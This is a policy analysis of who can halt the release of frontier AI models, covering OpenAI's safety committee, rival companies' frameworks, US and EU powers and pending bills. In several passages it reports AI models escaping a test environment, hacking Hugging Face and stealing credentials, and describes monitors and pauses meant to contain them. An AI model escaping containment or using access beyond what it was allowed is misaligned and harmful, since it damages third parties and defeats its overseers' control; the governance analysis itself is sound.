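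The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee inside the nonprofit. The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

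This veto is strong as written. The committee can act below the thresholds, so it can respond to a danger that nobody wrote a test for, as Kelsey did with thalidomide.

The ban on considering money is weaker than it looks, because the mission is so broad. A director who believes that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals can argue for a quick release without mentioning profit. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company that was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who opposed the restructuring. A delay that cut the company's value by 1% would therefore cost the nonprofit about $2 billion. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition warned that this could bias the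 committee toward speed.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the committee's grounds are, because the company has not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out some of the committee's powers. The chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes a broad view. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he describes concerns ranging from bioweapons to chatbots' effects on mental health. A broad reading covers slow harms that a short list would miss, but it also leaves the committee free to expand its own grounds, as ethics boards did.

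It is also unclear what happens if the committee does not act. If its approval is required, a model cannot be released until the committee says yes. If it has only the power to halt a release, the release goes ahead unless the committee stops it. The California agreement contains both ideas, and OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the matter. The agreement also sets no deadline for the committee and names nobody who can overrule the committee. The nonprofit's board could presumably replace the members or narrow their powers, but it would have to notify California before making a material change.

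### What the committee did and what management did

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back.

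This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not said how many models the committee reviewed, which ones it delayed, or for how long. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were too short for anyone to mind. A better test would be a long delay to an important product over management's objection, but there is no public example of one.

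Most of OpenAI's known stops in 2026 came from management.

| When | What happened | Who acted, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2026 | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays while waiting for information | Committee |
| June and July 2026 | Decisions to continue a test of hacking skills, and later to restart it | Staff |
| From July 2026 | Oversight of the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in | Committee |
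| August 2026 | A two-week pause in part of training, and a longer hold on the largest run | Management |
| September 2026 | Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Management |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A second pause, covering training and evaluation of the most capable models | Management |
| November 2026 | New rules for review before each stage of a model's use | Management |

The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have pressed for some of the steps credited to management. But these pauses alone are not evidence that the veto works.

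The most serious incident happened before any release. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they copied private code and stole credentials. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed testing. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

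A committee that reviews only finished models will miss decisions like these. The agreements let OpenAI's committee oversee both model development and release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. A part-time board could hardly have judged each warning anyway. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop a test and a rule for when to do so.

OpenAI introduced a rule of this kind in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automated monitor that watches OpenAI's more capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within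 another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to stop, which makes sense when a break-in could do much more harm than an hour's pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The same announcement disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold longer. The announcement doesn't mention the committee.

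One reason for the pause was Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the framework did not yet specify any. OpenAI paused some of the work, tightened its security and restarted its largest run on 28 August. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that OpenAI had released Astra by early September and that the committee has the final say on such releases.

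Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. The company had published new requirements for isolating and monitoring its models, and could reasonably argue that these were enough. Not For Private Gain calls the measures improvised, since under the framework the standards were meant to exist before a Critical model did. Both descriptions seem fair. The weakness is that the company wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within three weeks of the first warning.

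OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that the company will make real sacrifices for safety. Reuters reported that the model had been due in October. It also reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Public information doesn't show whether the committee demanded the decision or only heard about it.

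Since then OpenAI has moved its reviews earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It also describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August limits still apply, a pause could take up to an hour to order and less than a minute to carry out, so faster detection would now help much more than stopping the output faster.

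### The coalition's objections and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain mainly objects that the committee lacks the staff to do its job. The members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired staff to give away money. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any dispute about how much that is. So the committee can probably get help if it asks. But if all the help comes from company employees, management will have hired the people who investigate for the committee and will know what they are investigating.

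The coalition also objects that the two boards are nearly identical. When it wrote in September 2026, Kolter was the only director it could identify who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The others had to switch between a duty to the mission and a duty to a company preparing to go public. Two directors who joined both boards that year also run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreements require yearly training on these divided duties, which may help directors recognise a conflict but won't remove it.

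The states had required a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He did not mention a seat on the company's board, so he may be that director. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Someone with those beliefs is unlikely to leave a veto unused out of complacency, but he has only one vote on the committee, and OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rule.

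The third complaint is that the Preparedness Framework is out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 the April 2025 text was 17 months old. It still described the committee as part of "the OpenAI Board", as if there were only one, and left out the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law, which the coalition calls a "watered-down" version of the older text. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators in some cases, while the newer document says only that the company "may" seek their input.

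OpenAI (2026) answers that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires, while the newer one applies the relevant parts to legal duties. This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but it doesn't explain why the older one went so long without an update. In August, the company acknowledged that it needed a broader approach and promised to revise the older framework. Under the newer framework, OpenAI must present material changes to the committee "for oversight" and publish its reasons within 30 days, but the text doesn't require the committee's consent.

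Staff changes are harder to assess. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether the team still exists matters because the safety committee can't weigh risks that nobody has measured.

### The dismissed researchers

A committee of outsiders also depends on employees willing to bring it bad news. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR,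 an outside evaluator of AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, particularly when its models can find weaknesses in other people's computers, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. Either way, the researchers' colleagues saw three people lose their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, the committee may receive fewer warnings even though its formal powers haven't changed.

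Outside evaluators could partly replace the missing warnings, since OpenAI can't dismiss another organisation's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised some of them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. To protect its sources, a committee could require the company to let any employee write to it directly, and to tell it before dismissing anyone who has done so, so that it can ask for the evidence while the person still has a job.

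### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, shared a deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that the board had not approved the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that after learning of the test, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch.

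Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that it had mixed in results from an early version, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later. The test was small, and a company might honestly have thought that a trial wasn't a release. That ambiguity is a drafting fault. OpenAI's current framework handles it better by covering some systems that only the company's own staff use, and significant changes in how the company deploys a model.

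The joint board also had no control over the software that delivered the model to users, so a partner could release the model without the board's approval. A stronger design would make the committee's approval a technical requirement. To launch a model, engineers would need a code that only the committee could issue, and any attempt to launch without one would leave a record.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

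Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves routine safety decisions to insiders. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had reached a dangerous level and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision before going ahead, but the policy gave neither body a vote on the release. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, became the officer in 2024. He knows the technology very well, and his standing makes him hard to push aside, but he also has a great deal to gain from the company's success.

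Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, so it could replace directors who tolerated reckless releases, but this would be a slow way to stop a particular release. Its trustees are not allowed to own company stock directly. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that the Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost every question outside the Trust's power.

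Anthropic's promise to pause has weakened. Under its 2025 policy, the company would withdraw a model and stop training more capable ones if it couldn't put the required safeguards or adequate temporary ones in place. TIME reported that under the third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Kaplan argued that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors continued. The company can still choose to pause at any time, but the new conditions make it easier to justify carrying on.

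Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 lists three internal councils that may approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council. A model that has reached such a level may go on general release only after the appropriate body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. If that body makes no decision, the release can't go ahead. But the list of councils begins with "such as" and ends with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which one has to agree. Senior executives lead the two DeepMind councils, and the framework gives no outside body the power to stop a release.

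| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the text calls for a pause | At the Critical level, until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Since 2026, when Anthropic leads the race and the risk is significant | No general release until a council accepts the safety case |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or designee, and the nonprofit's committee can halt it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | One or more internal councils |
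| Who may overrule a refusal | Nobody named, if the committee refuses | Nobody named, though the board can replace the chief executive | Nobody named |
| Who may amend the text | Management, after advice from staff | The board, after consulting the Trust (2025 policy) | The company |

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has committed to state governments that a body outside management will have the power to halt a release. Anthropic has better protection against management rewriting the rules, since its board must approve changes and the Trust elects most of that board. Combining both safeguards would improve on either alone. This comparison covers only the written rules, though, and a determined insider at Anthropic or Google might stop more releases than a distant committee at OpenAI.

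### When a competitor releases first

All three companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards if competitors don't match them. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

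Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which required the company to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. It describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and states that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same.

The case for such clauses is that a release adds less risk once a similar model is already available. In the earlier example, a delay cost $20 million and an accident $1 billion. Suppose the first company to release a certain kind of model creates a 5% risk of an accident, but a second similar model raises the total only to 5.5%, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model already can. The first release has an expected cost of $50 million, more than the cost of delay, so it should not happen. If it happens anyway, the second release adds only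 $5 million in expected cost, so holding it back would waste $15 million and leave the market to the less careful company.

The same figures can be used to argue against a competitor clause. If both companies release, they avoid $40 million in delay costs but create an expected loss of $55 million, so the public is $15 million worse off than if neither had released. If each company expects the other to go first, each may release a model it would not have released alone. A competitor clause makes that expectation more likely because everyone can read it. Companies also have an incentive to believe that a competitor's model is just as dangerous as theirs and less well protected, and they rarely have full access to check.

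OpenAI's conditions deal with part of this. Since the company must stay more protective than the competitor it cites, two companies with the same clause can't keep undercutting each other. The competitor's release must also have already happened, so a rumour isn't enough. But OpenAI's management decides whether the company has met the conditions. The advisory group may also count the risk from competitors' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are adequate, and that provision doesn't require a public announcement. Competition could therefore lower the standard without anyone formally using the clause.

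The committee could act as a check, because it can demand stronger safeguards even when the framework allows weaker ones, but it has to know when management is relying on a competitor's behaviour. A company that wants to keep such a clause should make the committee approve each use of it, limit the approval to one model and a few months, and require management to show what the competitor's safeguards are. If management can't find out, the original standard should stay in force.

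## Government power to block an AI model

A government can hold every company to the same rule, so no company needs to lower its safeguards because a competitor has. But as of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute written to let officials stop the release of a dangerous model. Officials review models under a formally voluntary arrangement, while Congress considers several bills that would let them block a release. The European Union has had a legal power of this kind since August 2026.

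### The American review

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the request as a sharp change of direction. National security agencies can get early access to the models with the strongest hacking skills, but the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). Reviewers who find a serious danger can only ask the company to wait, whereas the FDA can order a hold during its 30-day review of a drug trial.

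The administration finalized a framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does.

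A voluntary review can work like a licence because the government has other ways to hurt a company that ignores the review. It buys AI services, controls exports and can open investigations, so a company that expects to need its goodwill may treat a request to wait as an order. The requests are also growing. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

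Only documented cases could show how far this goes in practice, such as a model that officials held past its launch date or allowed to launch only on conditions. GPT-6.1 Astra, the best-known withheld model of the autumn, isn't one, since the reporting attributes that decision to OpenAI and its own tests. "Licensing" therefore reasonably describes the incentives, but it is not yet established that officials have acted that way.

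The secrecy is a serious defect whether the arrangement is lax or abusive, because outsiders can't tell which it is. When the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping its gene therapy, the company could refuse in public, and everyone could judge the argument. If officials ask an AI company to delay a model under an unpublished framework, nobody outside can check whether the reason was safety or whether a rival with the same test results got easier treatment.

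### Europe's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and applies its strictest rules to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

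The Commission can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the company to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the company withdraw or recall it. Before taking these measures, it can open a dialogue with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. The Act calls these measures "requests", but unlike American requests, they can lead to a fine if the company refuses.

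By default, companies can release a model without the Commission's approval. But the Commission can restrict a model on much broader grounds than a narrow safety veto would allow. Systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the harm doesn't have to be imminent or cause a minimum number of deaths. This lets the Commission act on slow or unfamiliar dangers, but it also leaves plenty of room for mission creep. The Act sets no expiry date for restrictions.

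So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The investigations may run into a gap in the law. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests that went wrong. If they are right, the Commission can't stop the experiment that created the danger, although it can take a finished product off the market.

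### The ban New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe releases before it took its final form. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires companies to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

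Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California, whose SB 53 also relies on disclosure and has no release ban. That aim is enough to explain the change, though technology companies had also lobbied against the bill. States were already moving toward transparency and away from liability, a shift the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

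New York's original ban would have let a company judge its own model's risk, and the state attorney general could have sued if the company got it wrong. This was not quite a safety veto, because nobody else would have reviewed the model before release. But a judge would have had a legal standard for stopping a model, and the first penalty could have reached $10 million. The final act caps the first penalty at $1 million, and a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may have broken no rule.

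### The bills before Congress

The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* has the most detailed emergency stop. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives and co-led it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains how the stop would work.

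1. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can cover development and internal use as well as release.
2. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
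4. Each order must state its basis, what it restricts and what would end it. Once the company meets those conditions, or the risk passes, the Secretary must lift the order.
5. The company can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it.

These rules fix several weaknesses of the FDA's clinical hold, such as its lack of an expiry date. Congress would also receive every order, so the company and the agency could not keep the reasons entirely to themselves. Covering internal use matters because of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

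In a fast market, expiry dates give less protection than they seem to. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra the month after that model had been due, so an order of that length could outlast a model's time as its company's best product. A Secretary who wanted to help a competitor could do even more damage by renewing the order once. A company might also defy an order, for which the penalty is up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than five hours, so the threat of criminal charges for wilful violations may deter it more than the fine.

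The definition of catastrophic risk also has gaps. It covers only risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". If criminals used a model for 20 separate attacks that each did $100 million in damage, none would qualify, even though the total would be $2 billion. The state laws also use the single-incident test, while an earlier federal draft left it out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The harm must also come from certain causes, such as weapons help that isn't publicly available, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control.

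The July bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. A Senate draft from September would do the same. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes that draft as combining a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. Hashim and colleagues found that three later proposals would not override stronger state laws. Trahan released a summary of the first, a revised FRONTIER Act, on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the second, the SAFE AI Act, the same day. Senator Adam Schiff announced the third, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

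The table compares them with the July bill and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. A dash marks a point missing from Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the December bills.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Unacceptable danger, and "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Lack of the required approval | Dangerous models | Imminent catastrophic risk from listed causes | Imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
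| Threshold | Government safety standards | — | No binding federal safety standards | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Independent organisations with a government licence | Independent evaluators who certify themselves |
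| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal government | Federal government | Commerce Secretary | Federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Burden of proof | Developer must meet the standards | Developer must win approval | — | Secretary | Commerce |
| Deadline | — | — | — | Testers report imminent risk within 72 hours | Evaluators report imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Appeal | Sponsors promise due process | — | — | Hearing, then courts in Washington | Court rules before any block |
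| Expiry | — | — | — | 45 days, or 90 for a final order | — |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Overridden | Overridden |

MONITOR would create a power of general approval rather than a narrow veto. If the regulator did nothing, a model would stay off the market unless the law made approval automatic after a deadline. American drug law switched from a veto to required approval in 1962, and critics have blamed the change for delays ever since. One clear advantage of approval over an emergency order is that officials don't have to notice a danger in time to act on it.

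The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers might be wise, but they are much broader than a veto over a dangerous release, and companies could not easily predict how officials would use them.

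Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the emergency power more modestly, as "targeted" authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the ordinary safety standards would arrive around July 2028.

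Any system that tests every model needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about OpenAI's proposed pre-release check, which would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five companies each submit six models a year and each review takes 30 days. An agency that can review two at a time will finish about 24 of the 30, so the backlog will grow by about six models a year. Officials would then have to delay safe models or rush their reviews.

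The institute also suggested that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors. That favours SAFE's approach over MONITOR's and FRONTIER's. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem by licensing private testers and having Congress's auditors report every year on the testers' independence. But each of the largest developers would still hire its own tester, as factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors.

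The July bill also requires those testers to judge whether a company has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Considering benefits can lead testers to the right answer where a pure safety test can't, such as for a hacking model that helps hospitals more than criminals. But it encourages the company to answer a finding of danger with a forecast of economic growth. The emergency power avoids this problem because the Secretary's finding concerns only the risk.

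### Anthropic's draft as a narrow veto

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

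On paper, these are the narrowest grounds of any of the proposals. They also leave out some of the July bill's causes, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, at least as Politico summarized them. The numbers define how large the harm must be but not how likely. A judge could accept a 2% chance of 60 deaths as an imminent risk, or could require the government to show that the deaths would probably happen. In the earlier example, blocking was worthwhile above a risk of 2%, so a judge who required a probability above 50% would reject nearly every worthwhile block.

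The procedure restricts the government more than the grounds do. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026), specifically a judge in Washington, D.C. (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

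Critics think this would take too long when a dangerous model is about to be released. An evaluator would have up to 72 hours to report after finishing an assessment, and Commerce would then have to build its case before a judge could start. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within days or even hours, but they do so on preliminary evidence, and a statute that demands a detailed case could discourage such orders. The July FRONTIER Act instead stops the model before the case is argued.

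Courts could also make worse decisions if they don't defer to the government. Judges are good at detecting a pretext, but few can judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a virus. In the dispute over the Delaney Clause, the D.C. Circuit accepted the FDA's risk estimates and decided only the legal question. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would also have to decide the scientific question, choosing between the company's experts and the government's.

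The angriest response was to the balancing rule, which requires the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

Courts read omissions closely, as they did with the Delaney Clause, so a judge could decide that Congress deliberately listed only the harms from blocking a model. This could happen even though Commerce has to prove in court the harm from not blocking it, and federal judges normally weigh the harm on both sides before they grant an injunction. Congress could add the harm from not blocking to the list in one line.

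The evaluators are the third weak point. They would register with Commerce but certify themselves, and the draft never lets Commerce set standards for them. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". A weak audit would matter even though Commerce must make its own case, because Commerce might never hear about a danger the auditor missed.

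Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. At present a state could try to get a court order under general law, such as public nuisance law. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get an order restricting a frontier model. If he is right, the bill would in some cases remove an existing way to block a model, even though it appears to create a new one.

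Anthropic's supporters have a good argument that a law letting a cabinet secretary stop a company's main product by signing a letter could be abused for political ends. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hashim, a critic of the draft, calls the draft the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch".

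The Plan B case supports the worry. If the health secretary had needed a court's permission to block the pill, she would probably have lost before the block took effect. A judge with a secure job is also much harder to pressure than an official the president can fire.

The draft also has a test that a court can apply, which Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, argues is far more useful than voluntary principles. He adds that companies which write their own rules tend to set standards they can meet, and that the result depends heavily on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". Even Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research that the July FRONTIER Act lacked.

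Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language, for a few congressional offices that wanted to see them that way. It did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas about slowing the pace of development were too new. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what terms it would accept, and that these were not good enough. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will revise the draft. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

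The July FRONTIER Act shows that Congress could protect companies from abuse without making the government go to court first. The Secretary would have to give reasons for an order, carry the burden of proof and let the order expire. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out some informal pressure. A company could still be wrongly stopped for a few weeks before a hearing. When a danger could kill thousands of people, that risk is better than a dangerous release while Commerce prepares its petition. It would also be sensible to require a judge to confirm any provisional order within a week or so, which would protect a company from a hostile Secretary without delaying the stop.

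### A danger that is likely but not imminent

Suppose testers find strong evidence that a new model can guide someone with ordinary training in biology through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. They estimate a 5% chance that someone will use the model in an attack within two years, and they estimate that an attack would kill about 10,000 people. Nobody knows of a plot, and making the virus would take at least several months.

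The expected toll is 500 deaths. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected loss is about $5 billion. Suppose also that a 45-day stop costs $450 million and gives the company time to add safeguards that halve the risk. The stop then avoids an expected loss of $2.5 billion, more than five times its cost, even though no attack is imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose. An attack that is months away and nobody has planned isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, and the court would owe no deference to an official who read "imminent" more broadly. The state could not step in either, because the draft would override its power to do so.

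The July FRONTIER Act might allow an order because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk could be present as soon as the model is available, even if the attack is a year away. The company would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The Secretary has a decent case, but a bill that depends on the distinction between a present risk and a present attack should state it explicitly. The revised FRONTIER Act would reach the same result if it kept the July definition, though it would let states apply stricter rules.

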